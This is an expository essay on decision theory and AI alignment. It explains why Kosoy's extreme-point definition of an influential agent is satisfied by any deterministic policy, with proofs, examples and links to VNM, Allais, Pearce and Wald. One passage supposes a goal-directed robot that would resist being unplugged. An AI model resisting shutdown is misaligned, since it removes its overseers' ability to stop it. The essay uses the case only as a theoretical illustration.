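# Why utility-based definitions of agent influence can be satisfied by any policy

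## Agents, policies, utility functions and the idea of influence

In decision theory, an agent is something that makes choices, and the standard account of how it should choose is expected-utility maximisation. The agent assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by its probability under a given option, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, adopted this account as a model of powerful machines. One of them, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, proposed that an influential system leaves nothing to chance that it could have determined itself, and showed that such a system behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

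Even a system that acts at random maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch at random. Suppose its motors follow a list of random numbers loaded in advance. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a run in which the robot twitches in exactly that order and 0 to every other run. The robot scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises this function. (If the numbers came from a truly random source, we could still write such a function, but only after the run.) It is therefore unclear what we learn about an influential system when we are told that it maximises utility. Much depends on what counts as an outcome, and explaining that requires some terminology.

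### A machine with two buttons

Imagine a machine with two buttons, L and R. A system presses twice, and then a light either comes on or stays off. The probability that it comes on is 0.2 after LL, 0.5 after LR, 0.8 after RL and 0.5 after RR.

Each press is an action, meaning anything a system outputs. An observation is anything it takes in, and here there is only one, the state of the light at the end. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given everything that has happened so far, so the four probabilities above fully specify the button machine's environment. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run, such as "R, L, on". The button machine has eight possible histories.

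A policy is a rule that gives the system's next action for every sequence of observations it might have received. It is deterministic if it never randomises. The button machine shows nothing between the first press and the second, so a deterministic policy for it is one of the four pairs of presses. If a lamp flashed red or green after the first press, a deterministic policy would specify a first press, a second press if the lamp flashed red, and a second press if it flashed green. There would then be eight policies, each including an instruction for a colour that may never appear. A policy doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the actions, so a person, a neural network and a printed table of instructions could all have the same one.

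The outcome space is the set of things that a utility function can assign different values to, and whoever sets up the problem has to choose it. For the button machine, it could be the eight histories, or only the final state of the light, in which case "R, L, on" and "L, L, on" are the same outcome.

Once the outcome space is fixed, every policy yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The outcomes can be of any kind, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) introduces lotteries with a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. If an outcome is just the state of the light, the policy RL yields "on" with probability 0.8 and "off" with probability 0.2.

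A mixture of lotteries is the lottery that results from choosing between them at random. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin and plays LL on heads and RL on tails. The light then comes on with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The policy LR gives the same lottery over the light without a coin. However, the two lotteries over full histories have no history in common, because the second press is always L with the coin and always R under LR.

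The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability, or Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ) if outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ and utility *u*(*x*ᵢ). With a utility of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", RL has the highest expected utility of the four policies, 0.8. Swapping the two utilities makes LL the best policy, also with 0.8. A utility function over full histories can also take account of the presses, which a function of the light alone cannot do. For example, if the light being on adds 10 and each press of R subtracts 4, perhaps because the button is stiff, the expected utilities are 2 for LL, 1 for LR, 4 for RL and −3 for RR. If each press of R subtracts 7 instead, RL drops to 1 and LL becomes the best policy, still at 2.

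### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument in 1944 for why preferences should take the form of expected utility. Their theorem (VNM for short) assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some probabilistic mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

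The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that contains every mixture of its members. Preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. In the entry's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok must then get 0.75 if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, or 4 if they get 1 and 5.

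The theorem shows only that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences, not that the agent computes expected utilities or has ever had anything like a utility in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function corresponds to something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to write preferences down, and the theorem is compatible with either view.

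The theorem also takes the outcome space as given. In a short reference entry, Abram Demski starts with "some set of outcomes" and builds all the gambles from it. The axioms don't help to choose that set, and the choice can determine whether someone violates them.

The best-known example is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais posed in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $2,400 is 1 and that of $2,500 is *x*, the first preference requires 0.34 > 0.33*x* and the second requires 0.33*x*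 > 0.34, so no value of *x* satisfies both.

But suppose that these people regard "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". If its utility is −1 and *x* is 1.05, the risky option in the first choice has an expected utility of 0.9965, just under the 1 of the certain money. In the second choice, the gamble on $2,500 has the higher expected utility, 0.3465 against 0.34. This removes the violation without any change in behaviour. It may well be the right account of Allais, since such disappointment is real. But the same method can make any behaviour consistent with maximising expected utility, and the utility function for the twitching robot takes it to the extreme by treating every sequence of twitches as a separate outcome.

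A machine's behaviour also reveals few of the preferences that the theorem's axioms govern, because the axioms cover a very large set of lotteries, most of which nobody will ever offer. When a system faces the button machine once, it picks one policy out of four, and this shows only that it did not pick the other three. If preferences are defined strictly by behaviour, some of the axioms become easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that completeness then holds automatically if a choice has to occur.

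### From agents to influence

Decision theorists usually treat the axioms as demands of rationality. Someone with circular preferences, for example, would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with the same goods and less money. A person who wants to be rational has reason to avoid that. It is less obvious why software should satisfy the axioms, and whether it does may depend on why we call it an agent.

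Kosoy distinguished three reasons for wanting a concept of agent in AI alignment. The first is to identify the systems that pose a risk. The second is to specify the systems that people would want to build, partly as a defence against the dangerous ones. The third is to give meaning to "human preferences", which an aligned AI is supposed to respect, since humans are also agents, at least roughly. The first calls for a description of dangerous systems, and the second for a prescription of what to build. The third involves both, because people already exist and can be described, but talk of their preferences is partly normative. Kosoy thought there were grounds to expect the three to converge on a single concept, but she worked only from the concern with risk.

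She reasoned that powerful unaligned agents are worrying largely because they are influential. They are likely to change their environment heavily, perhaps against the preferences of others who live there. So she asked what an influential system must be like, without assuming that it is rational or wants anything. Under her answer, the extreme-point condition, a system cannot select a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries available to it. If this worked as hoped, expected-utility maximisation would follow from influence, the feature that makes a system dangerous, rather than from an assumption of rationality.

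Kosoy set this out in an informal note. The note dates from late 2021 at the earliest, because it relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents in a physical world that she helped publish that November. The objection that any policy maximises some utility function was already familiar by then, and Kosoy raised it against her own result. She called the result vacuous for a system that acts repeatedly and whose outcomes include its own actions.

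### What would make the definition vacuous

A condition is vacuous when every candidate, or nearly every one, satisfies it. A claim that uses such a condition can still be true. Every influential system has a policy, for example, but so does a rock, if lying still counts as an action. Learning that a system meets a vacuous condition should not change what we expect of it. In particular, it gives us no new reason to fear the system, because the condition would imply the same things about the twitching robot.

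Whether a condition is vacuous depends on which policies are being tested. A condition that excludes only policies that randomise is vacuous for someone comparing deterministic programs, because they all satisfy it. Vacuity also depends on the outcome space, as the Allais case suggests. A useful definition of influence must exclude some systems that plainly lack influence, and for a reason connected with that lack.

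Part of the difficulty is that three properties are easy to confuse: being describable as a maximiser of something, pursuing a goal, and changing the world. The twitching robot can be described as a maximiser, but it does not seem to have a goal in the ordinary sense. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains having a goal in that sense as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, contrasts the twitching robot with one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. The second robot could use a secure power supply and might resist anyone who tried to unplug it, whereas the first would just stop when the current stopped. The two could look the same while the power is on and nobody interferes.

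Goals can also be hard to tell from habits in a system that does affect its surroundings. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. Its goal seems to be to eliminate blue things. But one room contains a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, and each time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect. A system with that goal would have destroyed the projector. The robot can still be described as a utility maximiser, because a utility function can reward firing at blue pixels.

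Influence is separable from both. A flood changes a valley without pursuing a goal. Now suppose someone has cut the wires behind the button machine, so the light comes on half the time whichever buttons are pressed. A player who wants the light on and tries every pair of buttons has a goal but no influence over the light. If the outcomes are full histories, however, the player still controls part of every outcome, because each history includes which buttons were pressed.

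## From influence to expected utility

If the button machine's only outcomes are the two states of the light, playing LR amounts to tossing a coin between LL and RL. Kosoy's extreme-point condition excludes such choices. The available set contains every lottery the system could bring about through its choice of policy. The system meets the condition if the lottery it selects is not a mixture of other lotteries in that set.

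The name comes from geometry. The convex hull of a set of lotteries consists of those lotteries and all their mixtures, and an extreme point is a lottery that is not a mixture of other lotteries in the hull. For the light, the hull runs from a probability of 0.2 to 0.8. Its only extreme points are the two ends, which LL and RL produce.

### What the condition requires

Kosoy justifies the condition with a system that could force lottery *m* or lottery *n*, but takes a lottery that amounts to *m* with probability *p* and *n* otherwise. The system has given up its ability to choose between *m* and *n* and in effect left the choice to a biased coin, even if, as with LR, chance enters only inside the machine. The condition still allows uncertain outcomes. RL leaves the light off one time in five, but the system could not have removed that chance, because no policy makes the light more likely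 to come on.

Kosoy calls a system that passes "locally" maximally influential because the condition is based on something like a partial order, not a score. A partial order ranks only some pairs, as "is an ancestor of" does within a family. LL and RL both pass, and neither ranks above the other. The condition also can't be used to compare systems with different available sets. With the machine's wires cut, the available set contains a single lottery, which can't be a mixture of others, so the player passes despite having no influence over the light.

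A system with a great deal of influence can also fail the condition. Suppose a burglar empties a house and tosses a coin to decide which door to leave by. If the outcomes include the door, the burglar has selected a mixture of outcomes and so fails. Kosoy compares the condition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that efficient systems leave no "free energy", or gains there for the taking. But a burglar who doesn't care about the door gains nothing by choosing one. The condition concerns how fully a system uses its influence, and a powerful system may have no reason to use all of it.

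### The proof for a finite set

When the available set is finite, a lottery is an extreme point if and only if some utility function gives it higher expected utility than every other lottery in the set.

To prove the first half, assume a finite number of outcomes and write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. A lottery is then a point in space. Let *s* be the lottery that the system selects, and let *K* be the convex hull of all the other available lotteries. Since *s* is not a mixture of the others, it lies outside *K*. Some point of *K* is closer to *s* than any other point of *K* is. Call it *q*, and define a utility function by

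*u*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *q*(*x*),

so that the utility of an outcome is the probability *s* gives it minus the probability *q* gives it.

Now take any lottery *r* in *K*. The straight path from *q* to *r* stays inside *K*, because *K* contains every mixture of its members. If this path set off at less than a right angle to the direction of *s*, its first steps would lead to points closer to *s* than *q* is, and there are none. In symbols,

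Σ (*s*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) (*r*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the expected utility of *r* minus that of *q*, so *r* does no better than *q*. The expected utility of *s* exceeds that of *q* by Σ (*s*(*x*) − *q*(*x*))², which is positive because *s* and *q* differ. So *s* has a higher expected utility than every other available lottery.

The argument is geometric and rests on the separating hyperplane theorem: a flat surface can always pass between a closed convex set and a point outside it. The surface consists of the points where some weighted sum of the coordinates has a fixed value. Here the coordinates are probabilities, so the weights can serve as utilities and the weighted sum is an expected utility.

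Conversely, suppose that *s* is the only available lottery that maximises expected utility for some utility function. Every other available lottery then has lower expected utility than *s*, and so does any mixture of them, because a mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its components. So *s* is not a mixture of other available lotteries, which means it is an extreme point.

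Both halves depend on *s* being the only maximiser. If ties were allowed, every choice would qualify, because every lottery maximises a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value.

The result also covers less than the VNM theorem. VNM starts from preferences over all lotteries and yields one utility function for all of them, whereas Kosoy's result starts from one choice from one set. In a set of two different lotteries, each is an extreme point. Each of the two choices people make in Allais's puzzle therefore fits some utility function, although no single utility function over sums of money fits both.

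Putting the two choices into one available set changes this. Suppose someone will face one or the other with equal probability and has to decide in advance what to do in each. The usual pattern, taking the certain money in one and the gamble on $2,500 in the other, gives an overall probability of 0.335 for nothing, 0.5 for $2,400 and 0.165 for $2,500. Taking the gamble on $2,500 both times would give probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, in the same order, and avoiding it both times would give 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The usual pattern is an even mixture of these two, so it fails the condition. The condition can therefore exclude common behaviour if the outcomes are as coarse as sums of money.

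### Four lotteries

Passing can still mean very little. Suppose a system can bring about any of four lotteries over three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Lottery | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* | Probability of *c* | Extreme point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| *n* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| *h* | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | No |
| *k* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |

Lottery *h* fails because it is half *m* and half *n*. Lottery *k* looks much like *h*, but it passes because it gives *c* a probability of 0.2. The other three lotteries each give *c* a probability of 0.1, so every mixture of them does too.

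As in the proof, we find the utility function by subtracting *h*, the mixture closest to *k*, from *k*. This gives utilities of −0.05 for *a*, −0.05 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*. Shifting and rescaling them gives 0, 0 and 1. The expected utility of *k* is then 0.2, and that of each other lottery is 0.1.

It is hard to see *k* as a sign of great influence. Someone betting on the outcome would be right 80% of the time under *m* or *n*, 45% under *h* and only 40% under *k*. The system that selects *k* passes because it makes *c* more likely by 0.1, and a smaller increase would be enough. A lottery of (0.44995, 0.44995, 0.1001) in place of *k* would also pass.

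The size of the margin does affect which utility functions fit. If *a* is worth 1 and *b* is worth 0, *k* is the best choice only if *c* is worth more than 4, or more than 3,500 with the smaller margin. But if a system values *a* and *b* equally and values *c* even slightly more, the smallest margin is enough.

Whether *k* passes also depends on options that the system never uses. Suppose the system could also bring about (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Then *k* would be a mixture of three lotteries, with weights of 3/7 on *m*, 3/7 on *n* and 1/7 on the new one, and it would fail even though the system was doing exactly what it did before. This is reasonable up to a point, since influence depends on what a system could have done as well as on what it did. But it means that nobody can tell whether a system passes by watching it, without also knowing the whole available set.

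### Extreme points that no utility function singles out

When an available set is infinite, for instance because a system can turn a dial to any position, extreme points and utility functions no longer match exactly.

We can plot each lottery over the same three outcomes on a graph, with the probability of *a* on the horizontal axis and the probability of *b* on the vertical axis. The probability of *c* is the remainder. In this example, the available lotteries fill a square running from 0.1 to 0.3 on each axis, together with a semicircle of radius 0.1 attached to its right side. The lottery *j* is at (0.3, 0.3), where the flat top of the square joins the curve smoothly.

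No available lottery gives *b* a higher probability than *j* does, which is 0.3. So if *j* were a mixture of other lotteries, each of them would also have to give *b* a probability of 0.3. All the other lotteries that do so lie to the left of *j* along the flat top, so no mixture of them can equal *j*, and *j* is an extreme point.

But *j* is never the only maximiser. Let *b* be worth 1 and *c* be worth 0. If *a* is also worth 0, every lottery on the flat top is a maximiser. If *a* is worth slightly more, the best lottery is on the curve to the right of *j*. If *a* is worth slightly less, the best lottery is the far left corner of the flat top. Utility functions that value *b* no more than *c* don't make *j* the only maximiser either.

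An exposed point is a lottery that is the only maximiser for some utility function. The proof of the converse still works for infinite sets, so every exposed point is an extreme point. But an extreme point need not be exposed, and *j* is an example. Kosoy originally overlooked this in the note, and a commenter named harfe pointed out the error.

In the corrected version, utility maximisers can approximate the system as closely as we like, because there is a sequence of utility functions, each with a single best lottery, whose best lotteries converge to the one the system selects. For *j*, each utility function sets *b* to 1 and *c* to 0, while the value of *a* goes from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 and so on. The best lottery is roughly (0.310, 0.2995) at the first step and (0.301, 0.299995) at the second. With finitely many outcomes, Straszewicz's theorem in convex geometry guarantees that every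 extreme point of a closed and bounded convex set has such a sequence.

harfe suggested another way out, which is to keep the other VNM axioms and drop continuity. A system could maximise the probability of *b* and use the probability of *a* only to break ties, and it would then select *j* exactly. Such a system would prefer any chance of *b*, however small, to the certainty of *a*. No gamble between *b* and *c* would be exactly as good as *a*, although continuity requires that one should be.

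Kosoy also replied that a system which selects a point like *j* may not be quite maximally influential, because this is "very close to delegating some decision power to chance". Every lottery on the curve has mixtures arbitrarily close to it, just inside the curve, so closeness alone can't be the reason. *j* is special because any utility function it maximises assigns the same expected utility to every point on the flat top, where the mixtures lie.

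The problem doesn't arise when a system has finitely many actions and observations and stops after a fixed number of steps. It then has finitely many deterministic policies, and randomising only mixes their lotteries, so every extreme point is exposed. Kosoy wasn't sure whether the same holds when the process goes on forever.

### Relatives in economics, game theory and statistics

Kosoy hadn't seen this result elsewhere, but thought it might well exist in the decision theory literature. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) used its main condition as an axiom in *Random Expected Utility*, where they studied when variation in an agent's choices could come from a utility function that varies at random. Under their axiom "extreme", the agent has zero probability of choosing a lottery that is not an extreme point of the options on offer. Together with three other axioms, this is necessary and sufficient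 for the choices to maximise a random utility function.

Their axiom permits some behaviour that Kosoy's condition excludes. An agent that picks *m* half the time and *n* the other half satisfies the axiom, because each pick is an extreme point. If we treat the random draw as part of the agent's policy, that policy yields *h*, and the agent fails the axiom. An observer would see the same choices in both cases.

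Two older theorems use the same geometry to find probabilities from known payoffs, whereas Kosoy finds a utility function from known probabilities. One is a lemma in Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), which studies what we can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. A strategy is strictly dominated if some mixed strategy, meaning a random choice among strategies, does better whatever the opponent does. Pearce proved that in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponent if and only if it is not strictly dominated.

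Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* gives an example in which three actions yield 2, 1 and 10 in one possible world and 2, 10 and 1 in another. We can read the two worlds as two moves by an opponent. The first action is safe, since it yields 2 in both worlds. Neither of the risky actions is better than the safe one in both worlds, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each, so it dominates the safe action. The safe action is also never the best response, because whatever probabilities the player assigns to the opponent's moves, at least one of the risky actions has an expected payoff of 5.5 or more.

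Pearce derived the lemma from a result about zero-sum games, as Zimper (2005) explains in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*. Zimper proved it with a separating hyperplane and extended it to certain infinite sets of strategies. In this version, each coordinate is the payoff against one of the opponent's strategies, and the weights are a belief about what the opponent will do. Zimper did not need an approximating sequence. The lemma requires only that a strategy be among the best responses, so ties like the one along the flat top are allowed.

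Abraham Wald had worked on a similar problem in statistics. A statistician has to choose a rule for turning data into a decision without knowing which of several probability distributions produced the data. Under each distribution, a rule has a risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus any cost of gathering the data. A Bayes solution is a rule that minimises the average risk for some prior probabilities over the distributions. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution whose risk is at least as low under every distribution.

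Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the fuller treatment. One rule is uniformly better than another if its risk is never higher and is lower under at least one distribution. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is uniformly better. With finitely many distributions and decisions, and data gathered in one stage, the Bayes solutions form a complete class. For more general problems, Wald also admitted Bayes solutions "in the wide sense", whose average risk need only approach the minimum along a sequence of priors. Kosoy adopted much the same remedy, with utility functions in place of priors.

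Wald's theorem allows coin tosses that the extreme-point condition would exclude. In one of the book's examples, a statistician sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to decide which of two distributions they came from. The probability of a 1 is 1/3 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second. With equal priors, two 0s favour the first, two 1s favour the second, and one of each favours neither. A rule that tosses a fair coin when the digits differ is wrong a third of the time under either distribution, and Wald points out that it minimises the worst-case risk. But this rule is a mixture of two others, one that always picks the first distribution when the digits differ and one that always picks the second.

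These theorems don't show how someone reaches a decision. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) showed that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This holds even for someone who considers only the worst case.

The reasons for accepting the theorems also differ. The safe action in Demski's example is a mistake by the player's own standard, because the coin toss pays more in either case. But no single lottery is better than *h* under every utility function. Lottery *m* is better for a system that prefers *a* to *b*, and *n* is better for one that prefers *b* to *a*. So we can't say that a system that selects *h* has lost anything unless we already know its preferences, and the argument for excluding *h* has to rest on the idea of influence alone.

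### An opponent that predicts

A system sometimes has to randomise to have influence. Suppose a system hides a coin in its left or right hand, and its opponent has read its program. The outcome is a win for the system if the opponent guesses the wrong hand, and a loss otherwise. If the program is deterministic, the opponent works out which hand it will choose and always guesses correctly. If the program picks each hand with probability 1/2, the opponent is wrong half the time.

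Hiding the coin in the left hand always loses, and so does hiding it in the right, but randomising wins with probability 0.5. No mixture of certain losses can produce a win, so the lottery from randomising lies outside the convex hull of the other two, and the system passes. Randomising is also the only option that maximises expected utility when a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0.

Some ways of randomising fail. If the system chooses the left hand with probability 0.3, the opponent always guesses the right hand, and the system wins with probability 0.3. This fails because it is a mixture of the certain loss and the even chance. A certain loss passes because it is the other end of the hull and would be the best choice under a utility function that rewards losing.

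The button machine can't produce a case like this because its light responds only to the presses, so tossing a coin between two policies gives only a mixture of their lotteries. The opponent, however, responds to the policy itself, including the fact that it randomises. The definition of an environment used so far doesn't allow this, because it makes each observation depend only on what has already happened.

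*Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026) models agents who face a forecaster of this kind. Such an agent values a lottery at its expected utility plus a measure of surprise, which depends on an adversary's forecast. A mixture of two lotteries can then be worth more than either of them, and the agent will typically randomise. Under expected utility alone, a mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts, so it can't be worth more than both.

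The outcome space determines which description fits the coin game. If the outcome is the hand that holds the coin, the random policy is an even mixture of left and right, so it fails the condition and no expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer it. If the outcome is a win or a loss, the same policy meets the condition.

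## Why every deterministic policy passes

The systems that worry Kosoy act many times, and each action depends on what the system has observed so far. Her result applies to them without any new mathematics, because an outcome can be anything, including a complete record of a system's actions and observations.

Suppose a system alternates endlessly between taking an action and receiving an observation. The environment is fixed, and an outcome is a full history. Each deterministic policy yields a lottery over histories, and the available set consists of these lotteries. Kosoy called her own result vacuous in this setting because, for any policy, we can write a utility function that favours it. Daniel Dewey and Rohin Shah had already described versions of this construction. The utility function for the twitching robot is a simple case, and the general case must also allow for observations.

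### A utility function built from a policy

Take any deterministic policy π. Go through a history step by step and compare each action with the one that π prescribes after the observations so far. If they match at step *t*, add 2⁻ᵗ. If they don't, add nothing. In symbols,

*u*(*h*) = Σ 2⁻ᵗ [*a*ₜ = π(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the contrived utility function for π.

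For example, in the version of the button machine where a lamp flashes red or green after the first press, let π be the policy of pressing L first, then L again after red or R after green. A history that begins "L, green, R" earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 for those two presses. One that begins "L, green, L" earns 1/2, and one that begins "R, red, L" earns 1/4.

A system that follows π matches at every step, so it scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the highest possible score, whatever it observes. (If the process stops after *n* steps, the total is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

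For any other policy, let *q*ₜ be the probability that its action at step *t* is the one π prescribes. Its expected utility is Σ 2⁻ᵗ*q*ₜ, which equals 1 only if every *q*ₜ is 1. In that case, the policy takes the same actions as π with probability 1. The observations also have the same probabilities, because the environment responds only to past actions and observations. The two policies therefore yield the same lottery. So any policy that yields a different lottery has some *q*ₜ below 1, and its expected utility is less than 1.

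So the lottery that π yields is the only maximiser, which makes it an exposed point and therefore an extreme point. The formula for *u* doesn't include the environment's probabilities, so the same function ranks π highest in every environment, even one in which the observations are pure noise, unaffected by anything the system does.

If histories are endless, the utility function must also be continuous, which roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they differ only in the remote future. Otherwise, two lotteries could be arbitrarily close and still have very different expected utilities. The contrived function is continuous because all the steps after the *n*th are together worth only 2⁻ⁿ, so two histories that agree for ten steps can't differ in utility by more than 1/1,024.

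Kosoy wasn't sure whether an endless process could produce extreme points that are not exposed. When the outcomes are full histories, the available set has no such points, because the contrived function exposes every lottery in it.

### The all-or-nothing version

A simpler function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it matches π and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it never deviates from π. The policy π scores 1, and any policy that yields a different lottery scores less.

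This function isn't continuous over infinite histories. A policy that departs from π once and otherwise copies it scores 0, however late the departure comes. Under the halving weights, its score gets closer to 1 the later the departure comes. The difference doesn't matter if the process stops after a fixed number of steps, because there are then only finitely many histories.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, then training an agent on the rewards this model gives. They used a function similar to the one above to argue that a suitable reward function exists. It rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to *H*, the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. This makes the intended behaviour optimal.

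The argument needs a policy that can keep the history inside *H* whatever the environment does. If *H* consists of the histories that fit a given policy, following that policy is enough. The behaviour doesn't have to be good. If *H* were the histories of a robot that twitches in a set order, twitching would be optimal in the same way. Leike and colleagues relied little on the existence of the function, and went on to ask whether a reward model could represent it and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

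### Runs that end early

Shah's version of the construction adds 1 to the utility for each step where the action matches the policy. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, pointed out that this can fail if a run can end early.

Suppose a system can press "stop", which ends the run, or "go", which continues it for up to ten steps in all. Let π prescribe "stop" at the first step and "go" at every later step. A system that follows π stops at once and collects 1. A system that always presses "go" gets nothing for the first step, but its next nine presses match π, so it collects 9. The function was meant to favour π, but it gives a higher total to a policy that does the opposite of π at the only step π reaches.

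Krueger's fix was to give 0 on every step after the system departs from the policy. Pressing "go" at the start then earns 0 for the whole run. The all-or-nothing function doesn't have this problem, because it scores the complete history and gives no credit for length.

If the weights halve at each step, π is a maximiser but not always the only one. Stopping at the first step earns 1/2, and the later steps can't add up to more than that. But if the run can go on forever, they add up to exactly 1/2, so π ties with the policy of always pressing "go". Weights of 3⁻ᵗ would break the tie, since the first step is then worth 1/3 and all the later steps together only 1/6.

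Shah replied that he had assumed runs don't end early, in which case either version works. Kosoy's histories are all infinite, so the caveat doesn't affect her case. The contrived function does need some care, but the repair is easy.

### What the condition still excludes

The extreme-point condition still excludes randomising. Suppose a policy sometimes reaches a point where it presses L with probability 0.3 and R with probability 0.7. Two other policies agree with it everywhere else, but at this point one always presses L and the other always presses R. The randomising policy's lottery over histories is a mixture of theirs, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Their lotteries differ because both policies sometimes reach this point and the histories record the press, so the mixture is not an extreme point and the randomising policy fails the condition.

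We can also remove all the randomness at once. Before it starts, the system can toss every coin it might need and use the results to list what it will do after each sequence of observations. That list is a deterministic policy. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), which deals with systems that can't see the full state of their environment, uses the term "mixed policy" for a random choice of deterministic policy made before the system starts. With a finite number of steps, every mixed policy has an equivalent that randomises along the way.

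For the other direction, *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (Yu, 2022) proves a general theorem that covers endless processes. Yu draws an infinite sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each possible sequence makes the randomised policy deterministic, and averaging over the sequences recovers the original probability of every set of histories.

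This exclusion probably has little to do with influence. A robot that twitches according to a preloaded list passes, while one that uses a truly random source inside itself fails, even though neither affects anything beyond its own motors. If the random source is instead outside the robot, as static on a radio it listens to, then the static is an observation. "Twitch left if the static is loud, otherwise right" is a deterministic policy, so the robot passes. Whether the robot is excluded therefore depends on where we draw the line between the system and its environment.

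An opponent that reads the system's program can remove even this exclusion. In the game with the hidden coin, suppose the opponent guesses left whenever the two hands are equally likely, and the outcome records both the hand and the guess. A system that picks each hand with probability 1/2 then puts the coin in its right hand half the time, while the opponent always guesses left. Every other policy that leads the opponent to guess left uses the right hand less than half the time, so no mixture of their lotteries can reproduce this one, and the randomising system passes.

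Whether a policy meets the condition also doesn't depend on what it prescribes after histories that never occur. Suppose the green bulb in the lamp is dead, so the lamp always flashes red. Two policies that differ only in what to press after green then yield the same lottery, so every utility function over histories ranks them equally. The contrived function therefore singles out a lottery rather than a policy. We can't infer from the fact that a system passes what it would do if the bulb were replaced.

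### Rewards that see less than the full history

A simpler contrived function works if the policy depends only on the current state of the environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every such policy is optimal for a reward function that gives −1 whenever the system takes an action the policy never takes in that state, and 0 otherwise.

This also works for randomised policies, but other policies tie with them. If a policy presses L and R equally often in some state, the function gives 0 for either button, so a system that always presses L does just as well. A deterministic policy allows only one action in each state, so every other policy does worse unless it differs only in states the system never reaches. Kosoy's requirement that the maximiser be unique therefore excludes randomised policies.

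*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) gives a geometric counterpart. An occupation measure lists how often, on average, a system takes each action in each state. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the expected number of visits is finite, its occupation measure is also an extreme point of the set of occupation measures.

But some deterministic policies fail by this coarser standard. Suppose the state never changes and the system presses a button twice, choosing L or R each time. If the reward depends only on the button, pressing L and then R earns the average of what two presses of L and two presses of R would earn, so it can't be the single best policy. A utility function over full histories can make it the single best policy, because it can depend on the order of the presses.

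### A choice and a ranking

Expected utility is a stricter condition if we know how a system ranks all its policies, not just which one it selects. For example, four of the lamp machine's policies begin with L. Two of them press the same button after red as after green, and the other two switch buttons according to the colour.

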